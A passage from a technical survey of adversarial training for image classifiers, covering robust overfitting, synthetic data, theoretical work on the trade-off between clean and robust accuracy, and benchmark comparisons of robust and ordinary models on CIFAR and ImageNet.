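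The largest gains come from synthetic images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated images with a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images. They mixed these with the originals and kept the number of images per epoch constant, so an epoch took no longer than before. The robust accuracy figures below are for a WRN-28-10 network under AutoAttack.

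| Synthetic images | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

About 500,000 synthetic images were enough to eliminate the decline. As the number of synthetic images grew, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose, because the network no longer had the capacity to fit all the training data. Longer training then helped again. With 20 million synthetic images, extending the run from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%.

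The synthetic images have to be good. When Wang and colleagues reduced the generator's steps per image from 20 to 5, robust accuracy with a million synthetic images dropped from 63.35% to 57.78%. With good synthetic images, CutMix and four other kinds of augmentation did no better than ordinary crops and flips.

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call synthetic data arguably the most effective remedy so far. They also train the classifier to match the internal representations of the diffusion model that generates the images. On CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of a vision transformer from 71.31% to 72.03%. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4 brightness steps, a ConvNeXt-B network reached 49.40% with plain adversarial training, 54.34% with 4 million synthetic images and 56.42% when representation matching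 was added. These results are for image classifiers. A generator trained on driving footage might produce few convincing examples of rare objects, so engineers should still save the network with the best validation result on perturbed images.

### When overfitting is harmless

Adversarial training can also fit its training data almost perfectly without losing robustness, at least in theory. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove this for a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. In their model of the data, one patch carries a signal of length ‖μ‖ that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise of standard deviation σ in each of d values. The signal-to-noise ratio is

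SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d).

With N training images and an attack that can move each patch by a distance τ, the outcome depends on the size of the attack:

- **Small attacks**, with τ up to about ‖μ‖ divided by a logarithm of the network's width: overfitting is harmless if N × SNR² is at least some constant. Ignoring that constant, 100 images need an SNR of 0.1, and 10,000 images need only 0.01.
- **Moderate attacks**, with τ up to a constant fraction of ‖μ‖: the network gives all patches nearly equal attention and behaves like a linear model. Overfitting can still be harmless, but it takes a higher N × SNR² and longer training.
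- **Attacks at least as large as the signal**, with τ ≥ ‖μ‖: no classifier can get its error under attack below 25%.

In the first two cases, the error on perturbed test images is at most

exp(−C × d × SNR² × (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²),

where C is a constant. An attack half as long as the signal therefore cuts the exponent to a quarter of its value without an attack. In experiments with 2 to 22 artificial training examples, the boundary between success and failure followed N × SNR² as predicted. Tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with noise added to the images, gave a similar pattern.

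Engineers can't yet use the theorem to decide when to skip early stopping. It requires the number of values in each patch to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of training images. For 50,000 images that square is 2.5 billion, while a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values. The theorem also assumes that every label is correct, and in the first two cases the attack is too weak to erase the signal, so it doesn't cover the ambiguous images that Dong, Liu and Shang blame for robust overfitting.

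## Must a more robust model be less accurate?

Nobody has shown that a more robust model must be less accurate on photographs. In some artificial tasks, every classifier must lose clean accuracy to gain robust accuracy. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on photographs too, but at least part of the drop comes from the training methods and from having too few images. These findings concern adversarial perturbations, and natural changes such as fog need separate evidence.

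People who say that robustness and accuracy conflict may be making any of three claims:

- **No classifier can have both.** The conflict lies in the images and labels themselves, so better training and more data would not remove it.
- **Current methods do not find a classifier that has both.** Such a classifier exists, and better training could find it.
- **Finite data do not suffice.** Such a classifier exists, but the training images do not contain enough information to identify it.

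An experiment in which adversarial training lowers clean accuracy is consistent with all three claims, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

### A task in which no classifier has both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that the conflict is unavoidable in an artificial task. The classifier has to work out a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from two kinds of feature:

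- One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. With η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. But the average of 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

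An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can lower the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 when y is +1. The sign of their average then matches y only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and it still gives 95% accuracy.

The following argument covers every way a classifier could combine the two kinds of feature. Let A be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and B its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong, both averaged over the two classes.

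1. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then pA + (1 − p)B ≤ δ.
2. The attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η towards the other class. The weak features then have exactly the distribution they would have in that class.
3. An attacked input whose strong feature is right now looks like an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked input right only if it would get the unaltered one wrong, which happens with probability B. By the same reasoning, it gets an attacked input whose strong feature is wrong right with probability A.
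4. Robust accuracy is therefore at most pB + (1 − p)A. Since p is at least one half, this is no more than p/(1 − p) times the clean error pA + (1 − p)B. So

robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, robust accuracy is at most 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%. To reach 99% clean accuracy, the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of the cases where the strong feature is wrong. Under attack the strong feature is usually right, but the classifier cannot tell these cases from the ones where it is wrong, so it still follows the weak features. The limit on robust accuracy is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy, 76 points higher than at 99%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the 95% limit.

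The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier was trained or on how much data, so it supports the claim that no classifier can have both high accuracy and high robustness, but only for this task. *VanillaBench* goes further than the theorem when it cites the analysis as showing that the trade-off is inherent. The limit depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong. If p were 1, a classifier could ignore the weak features and be perfect on both measures. Whether a similar limit applies to photographs depends mainly on whether some images can be classified correctly only with the help of patterns that an attacker can reverse.

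### Do photographs contain such weak features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs are full of predictive patterns that small changes can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

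E[y × f(x)] > 0,

and robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

E[min_δ y × f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. In the artificial task above, the scaled average of the weak features scores 0.95 on the first test and −0.95 on the second, while the strong feature scores 0.90 and 0.84. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness on the first test, so it favours the average of the weak features.

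To test whether real images contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then changed its label to that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "ship". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. They also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with a few broad animal classes.

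| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising because the visible content consistently points to a wrong class. If every dog is labeled "ship", a network that relies on what dogs look like will call real dogs ships. The network still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, far above chance, so it must have learned something that occurs in both the perturbations and ordinary photographs.

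In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good robust accuracy, which suggests that much of the vulnerability comes from the data.

Critics have questioned how much this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really useful, since if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some adversarial perturbations do not exploit such features.

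Robust training can reduce clean accuracy partly because it stops the network from using non-robust features, which carry real information. But the existence of these features does not prove that the loss is unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple data distribution that contains non-robust features and still allows a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy, which robust training finds but ordinary training misses.

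### Splitting robust error in two

An image counts as a robust error either because the model already gets it wrong or because an attacker can make the model get it wrong. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use this to write

R_adv,ε(f) = R(f) + B_ε(f).

Here R(f) is the ordinary error, also called natural error. B_ε(f), the boundary error, is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. The hypothetical classifier with 95% clean accuracy and 1% robust accuracy has a natural error of 5% and a boundary error of 94%.

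Reducing natural error can increase boundary error. In one example, the inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. The most accurate classifier matches the stripes exactly. Its natural error is 0%, but every point lies within ε of another stripe, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive has a natural error of 50% and a boundary error of 0%, so its robust error is lower. No classifier can do well on both measures in this example because the attack can move any point into the other class. If the classes are far enough apart, training can move the decision boundary away from the images without adding natural errors.

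TRADES, the training method that came out of this work, minimises both parts at once:

min_θ Σᵢ { loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β × max_{‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε} loss(f(xᵢ), f(x′)) }.

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second does not depend on the label, unlike the loss in plain adversarial training, so it penalises any change of answer, even if the original answer was wrong. The weight β, written 1/λ in the original paper, controls the trade-off between fitting the labels and keeping the output steady. TRADES approaches ordinary training when β is near zero, while a very large β pushes the network towards a constant answer.

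The table shows the effect of β for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 8 brightness steps.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, with perturbations of a tenth of the brightness range, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 0.25 points and raises robust accuracy by 4.6. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends on the task, and engineers have to choose β on validation data for their own task.

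Tsipras and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they left half the images in each adversarial training batch unaltered. At 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7% and robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. Curves like these cover only one training method on one dataset, so they do not show whether another method could raise both accuracies.

### How far apart are the classes in real datasets?

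If images of different classes are far enough apart, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image in four datasets to the closest training image of a different class. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

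| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual attack size ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row, the distance is more than twice the attack size, so attacks of that size can never turn two images from different classes into the same image.

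Yang and colleagues then prove that this kind of gap is enough. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and let a classifier choose the class whose nearest possible image is closest:

f(x) = the class i with the smallest dist(x, class i).

An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the image's own class remains the closest. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27 brightness steps, more than three times the usual attack size.

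On this basis, Yang and colleagues reject the view that the trade-off is intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the classes overlap in the task by Tsipras and colleagues, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and a normal distribution has no outer limit. The proof for that task also requires an attack at least as large as the distance between the class means.

But the theorem is about all possible images of each class, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. A sample from the task by Tsipras and colleagues would also look widely separated, although no classifier for that task has both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. With 10,000 weak features and 20,000 inputs, even the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, and the attack changes each feature by only 0.06. Yang and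 colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on the full distribution. They argue that any images close to another class must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

The proof also gives no practical way to build the classifier, because that would require every possible image of every class. Using only the training images gives a nearest-neighbour method, and a new photograph of a dog may well be closer, pixel by pixel, to a training image of a lorry than to any training image of a dog.

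Human vision is another argument that a model can be both robust and accurate. People classify images accurately and do not notice the perturbations that researchers usually test. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, people resemble the classifier that uses only the strong feature, which scores 95% on both measures but cannot reach 99%. Human vision therefore shows that a model can be robust at human levels of accuracy, but higher accuracy might still require giving up some robustness.

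### What if the classes overlap?

Real classes probably overlap a little, since some images are ambiguous even to people. Theoretical work from 2026 suggests that overlap does create a trade-off, but that it shrinks as the attack gets weaker. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare two ideal classifiers for a two-class problem. One has the highest possible clean accuracy, and the other has the highest possible robust accuracy against perturbations of size ε. Each divides the space of inputs into two regions. Within any bounded part of that space, the regions of the two classifiers differ by a distance of at most

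- C√ε if the boundary between the classes may have corners,
- Cε if the boundary is smooth,

where C depends on the data but not on ε. The two classes are almost equally likely near the boundary, so moving it slightly costs little clean accuracy.

Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier impossibility results, which they say concern simple classifiers, such as linear ones. But the bound by Tsipras and colleagues holds for any classifier. The two results are still compatible because Morris and colleagues assume that the inputs vary continuously, while the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' setup takes only two values. The constant C in Morris and colleagues' result can also be large enough to allow a big difference at any particular attack size.

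The guarantee also extends to finite training sets, but the number of examples it requires grows as ε^(−kd), where d is the number of input values and k is between 1.5 and 3. Even with d = 20 and ε = 0.03, that is more than 10^45 examples, ignoring constants. The theorem therefore describes what is possible in principle, and we can conclude little from it about networks trained on real datasets.

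*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean inputs even with unlimited data. It studies simplified transformers that learn to classify from examples in their input, with classes that follow overlapping normal distributions. Except in the simplest version of the data model, adversarial training leaves their clean error above the lowest possible.

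### Do current training methods miss the best classifier?

Current training methods do not produce a classifier for photographs that is both robust and accurate, though one may exist. To find out why, Yang and colleagues compared results on training and test images. Their adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images and about 93% of perturbed ones, but only 83.5% of unaltered test images and 43.5% of perturbed ones. An ordinary network correctly classified 93.8% of unaltered test images.

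The network was therefore flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on the training set, but this did not carry over to new images. Robust overfitting probably accounts for some of the gap, and the tendency of robust training to neglect rare examples may also contribute.

Adding dropout helped in some cases. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both measures improved, the original network was not at a hard limit. On CIFAR-10, however, dropout raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training by 1.7 points but slightly lowered its robust accuracy.

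Standard adversarial training, which perturbs all images equally, seems to give up some clean accuracy without gaining any robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the correctly classified images near the decision boundary, where a perturbation of less than one brightness step could change the prediction. When they weakened or removed the perturbations on these images only, robust accuracy hardly changed, while clean accuracy depended on the strength they chose. Weakening the perturbations on the remaining images badly reduced robustness. Their method uses a small fixed perturbation for the images near the boundary and adds a penalty term. They report a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than 14 related methods, but this does not show that the trade-off can be eliminated.

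There is also a theoretical reason to suspect the methods. In its ideal form, adversarial training picks the candidate classifier with the fewest errors on perturbed training examples. In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that this can fail even when one of the candidates is perfectly robust and accurate, and that for some sets of candidates, every method that must pick one of them fails.

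Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that a majority vote avoids this failure. Their procedure trains one robust classifier on every possible subset of the training data and lets them vote. When a perfect candidate exists, the number of examples needed is at most of the order of

(v + log(1/q)) / e,

where e is the permitted robust error, q is the permitted chance of failure, and v is the largest number of examples that the candidates can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning needs the same order of examples in the worst case. The proof rests on the fact that a classifier trained with a given example also gets every perturbation of it right. Only the classifiers trained without that example can err on it, and these cannot make many such errors together often enough to win the vote.

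Nobody can train a network on every subset of 50,000 images, although training on a random selection of subsets might approximate the vote. Deep networks can fit random labels on whole datasets, so v is probably larger than the number of training images and the formula gives no useful guarantee. The result matters mainly because it shows that a robust classifier can be learnable even when the standard procedure fails to find it.

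### Would more data remove the trade-off?

Adding correctly labelled training examples can increase clean error if the total is still too small. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain this with linear models. Suppose an input has three values and the true answer is the first, y = x₁. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 0. Training picks the linear rule that fits this example with the smallest weights, and that rule always predicts 0.

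If we add a second example, (1, 1, 0), with the correct answer 1, the smallest rule that fits both examples is x₁/2 + x₂/2, which wrongly uses the second value. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero with variances of 1 and 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to (1 + 10)/4, or 2.75. A third example, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine all the weights and bring the error to zero.

Adversarial training also adds perturbed images with correct labels. These teach the network what to predict near each training image, but may distort its predictions elsewhere. In this account, a perfect classifier exists and the network can represent it. The trade-off arises because many rules fit the training data and training finds the wrong one.

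Unlabelled images can help to rule out the wrong ones. Raghunathan and colleagues use a method called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a robust model on both sets.

Training the robust model on the ordinary model's labels keeps its predictions close to the ordinary model's across the whole range of images. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, this provably gives the robust model a clean error no higher than the ordinary model's and a robust error equal to its own clean error. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500,000 unlabelled images and perturbations of 8 brightness steps.

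| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images improved accuracy and robustness for both robust methods, so part of the original loss of accuracy came from a lack of data. Without the extra images, adversarial training was 7.9 points less accurate than ordinary training. With the same extra images for both, it was still 4.6 points less accurate.

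The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When the attacker could only rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about a tenth of their width, robust training did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 95.0%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. Robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

Experiments that varied the amount of labelled data found opposite trends. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when the set was large. They took this as a sign that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is inherent. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images, and suggested that it might vanish with unlimited data. Any conclusion about unlimited data from either experiment is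 an extrapolation.

In theory, a more robust model may or may not have to be less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and others for a task in which robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning, but a classifier can be both robust and accurate with unlimited data. The worst-case result by Hanneke and Shaeiri does not contradict that finding, because particular tasks can be easy for ordinary learning and much harder for robust learning. Raghunathan and colleagues also mention concurrent work in which the trade-off persists even with unlimited data if the perturbations are large enough to change the true answer.

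For photographs and small perturbations, nobody yet knows how much of the remaining accuracy gap could close with more data or better training. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, and even the newest robust models in the *VanillaBench* comparison are clearly less accurate than ordinary ones.

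## How much accuracy does robustness cost today?

On unaltered images, some of the strongest robust classifiers are about 4 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, 7 points on ImageNet and 14 points on CIFAR-100. Most robust models have a larger gap. The gap depends heavily on which ordinary model they are compared with, and papers on robust training rarely include such a comparison.

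### Comparing 186 robust models with ordinary ones

In July 2026, Bunzel published *VanillaBench* to supply the missing references. The robust models come from a public ranking that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, compile by testing each model with AutoAttack. Bunzel took all 186 models from four of its lists, dating from 2018 to 2024, and calculated for each

Δ = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of an ordinary reference model.

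The reference models include an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture, and the best and the median ordinary model on Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. The table gives the mean gap in percentage points.

| Dataset and attack size | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
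| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness steps | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 brightness steps | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, 4 brightness steps | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 |

The best ordinary models score 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best ordinary model available at the time, but the gaps barely changed because the best ordinary models appeared early.

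The measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The WRN-28-10 that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained with 20 million synthetic images has a clean accuracy of 92.44% on CIFAR-10, which is 7.1 points below the best ordinary model and 6.5 below the median. It is 3.6 points below the 96.0% reported for an ordinary WRN-28-10 in the architecture's original paper, but 2.3 points below the 94.78% of the ordinary WRN-28-10 on the RobustBench list.

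Engineers who have already chosen a network, perhaps because nothing larger fits the vehicle's computer, need to compare the robust model with an ordinary one of matched architecture, while those who can use any model should compare it with the best ordinary one. The second comparison reflects differences in size and training data as well as the effect of robust training, because the best ordinary ImageNet model, CoCa, is a large model trained on images and text.

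### How reliable are the gaps?

The matched gap for CIFAR-100 is probably too large. In 94 of the 184 matches, Bunzel could not find an ordinary result for the network and used a related network instead. The substitute for WRN-70-16 is WRN-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the most robust WRN-70-16 has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a stated gap of 20.21 points, which add up to exactly 95.34%. The CIFAR-10 score therefore seems to have been used in the CIFAR-100 comparison, where an ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. Exact matches alone give a mean gap of 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, but there are only ten. The corresponding gaps are 7.9 and 4.0 points for the two CIFAR-10 settings and 8.5 points for ImageNet.

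Even exact matches may understate the loss on ImageNet, because for many of these networks Bunzel used the accuracy from the original training recipe, and newer recipes give higher accuracy.

The averages also include defences that failed. Under the strongest known attacks, five of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the first row have a robust accuracy below 10%. One small network, designed so that its robustness can be proved, has a clean accuracy of 44.73%. The captions in *VanillaBench* give accuracy ranges that are too narrow for this group, because clean accuracy on the underlying list ranges from 45% to 95% and robust accuracy from 0% to 74%.

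The ten most robust models in each setting are a better guide to what was possible in 2024. On ImageNet they average 77.94% clean accuracy, 13.1 points below the best ordinary model but only 4.6 below the median. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of 8 brightness steps, they average 93.65%, 5.9 points below the best. On CIFAR-100 they average 74.87%, 21.2 points below the best.

Clean and robust accuracy have both improved over time. A well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The top model on the list, from 2024, has 93.68% and 73.71%.

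### Which models hold the records?

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* has 93.60% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It is a WRN-94-16 with an added operation, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. But RobustBench also lists the result of a stronger attack, which computes gradients using a smoother approximation of MeanSparse. This attack lowers robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse.

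On ImageNet, the apparent gain from MeanSparse also came from an attack that was too weak. *VanillaBench* lists a Swin-L network with MeanSparse at 62.12% robust accuracy, while Croce and colleagues give 58.92% under the strongest known attack and 59.56% for a Swin-L without MeanSparse.

Two sets of results outside *VanillaBench* are better on most measures. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained transformers on the two CIFAR datasets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a billion-parameter transformer for ImageNet using a method called AdvXL.

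| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | −3.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/2 | 82.45% | 44.07% | −13.6 |
| ImageNet | ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | 83.9% | 71.0% | −7.1 |

The attack sizes are the same as in *VanillaBench*. These robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, so a stronger attack might lower them too. Researchers still use the older generation of models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study from November, includes Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L among its high-performing robust classifiers.

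### What do more data and larger models recover?

Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 comes from a lack of training images. When they trained ViT-B/2, a smaller transformer, on the original images alone, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When they drew 90% of the training images from a set of 50 million synthetic ones, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%, both about 17 points higher.

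Larger networks and longer training added less. Under AutoAttack, ViT-B/2 had 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs. Tripling the training time raised these to 94.92% and 72.52%. The record of 95.76% and 74.97% came from the larger ViT-L/2 after 10,000 epochs. Training this long would normally risk robust overfitting, but with this much synthetic data Wu and colleagues used the network from the end of training.

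They also found that a stronger emphasis on robustness can lower both clean and robust accuracy. Raising the TRADES weight β from 2 to 6 cut clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%. In the ResNet-18 experiments by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, by contrast, a higher β had increased robustness.

Wang, Li and colleagues varied network size, the amount of data and training length on ImageNet. The robust accuracies below are for a 20-step PGD attack.

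| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (1.3 million) | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | plus ImageNet-21K (13 million), same training length | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | plus ImageNet-21K, longer training | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | plus ImageNet-21K, longer training | 79.0% | 60.5% |
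| ViT-H/14 | plus DataComp-1B (1.3 billion), much longer training | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points when training on ImageNet alone, but by 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K, so the larger network needed more data to be worthwhile.

AdvXL makes training on this scale feasible by starting with small images and a single attack step, then finishing with a short period of full-size images and three steps. The record model still took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much without these savings.

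Ordinary models also become more accurate with more data and parameters, so the gains do not mean that the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models shrank by the same amount. To measure that gap for AdvXL's largest network, researchers would need to compare it with an ordinary network of the same design trained on the same images.

### Combining a robust model with an ordinary one

Another approach is to run an ordinary and a robust classifier side by side and combine their scores. Suppose the robust model has a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4. On an unaltered photograph of a cyclist, the robust model wrongly ranks "pedestrian" first and gives "cyclist" a score of 0.45, while the ordinary model gives "cyclist" 0.99. The combined score for "cyclist" is 0.67, so the classification is correct. Under attack, the ordinary model's score for "cyclist" drops to 0.01, but the robust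 model's is 0.90. The combined score is 0.54, so the classification is still correct. This works only if the robust model is more confident when it classifies an attacked image correctly than when it misclassifies an ordinary one.

One such mixture, MixedNUTS, recovers a good deal of clean accuracy while losing about one point of robust accuracy. The table compares it with strong single models on the RobustBench lists.

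| Dataset | Single robust model, clean / robust | MixedNUTS, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% / 70.69% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.66% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

Adaptive smoothing, a related method that adds a third network to control the mixing, raises clean accuracy further on CIFAR-100. RobustBench lists it at 85.21%, 10 points above the single model, but its robust accuracy is 38.72%, almost 4 points below. These methods partly avoid the loss of accuracy but require more computing power, because a vehicle would have to run at least two networks on every frame.

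### New training methods in 2026

Changes to the training method alone have recovered much less accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues weakened the perturbations on images near the decision boundary, which raised the clean accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 from 87.49% to 87.54% and its robust accuracy from 50.96% to 51.76%. The same architecture reached 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy with 20 million synthetic images and much longer training.

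*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* offers a cleaner measure of the cost than most of *VanillaBench*, because it compares the same pretrained network before and after adversarial fine-tuning. With perturbations of 8 brightness steps and no synthetic images, the results for the transformer ViT-B were:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy after |
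|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.26% | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.10% | 64.14% | 22.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.94% | 58.82% | 14.92% |

Robust accuracy was 0% on all three datasets beforehand. A team with one graphics card and a modest dataset should probably expect losses closer to these 11 to 22 points than to those of the records. The new method in the same study updates only the roughly 5% of parameters that matter most for robustness. On CIFAR-10 it slightly raised robust accuracy, to 41.61%, but lowered clean accuracy further, to 82.55%. Its main benefit is that training needs less memory.

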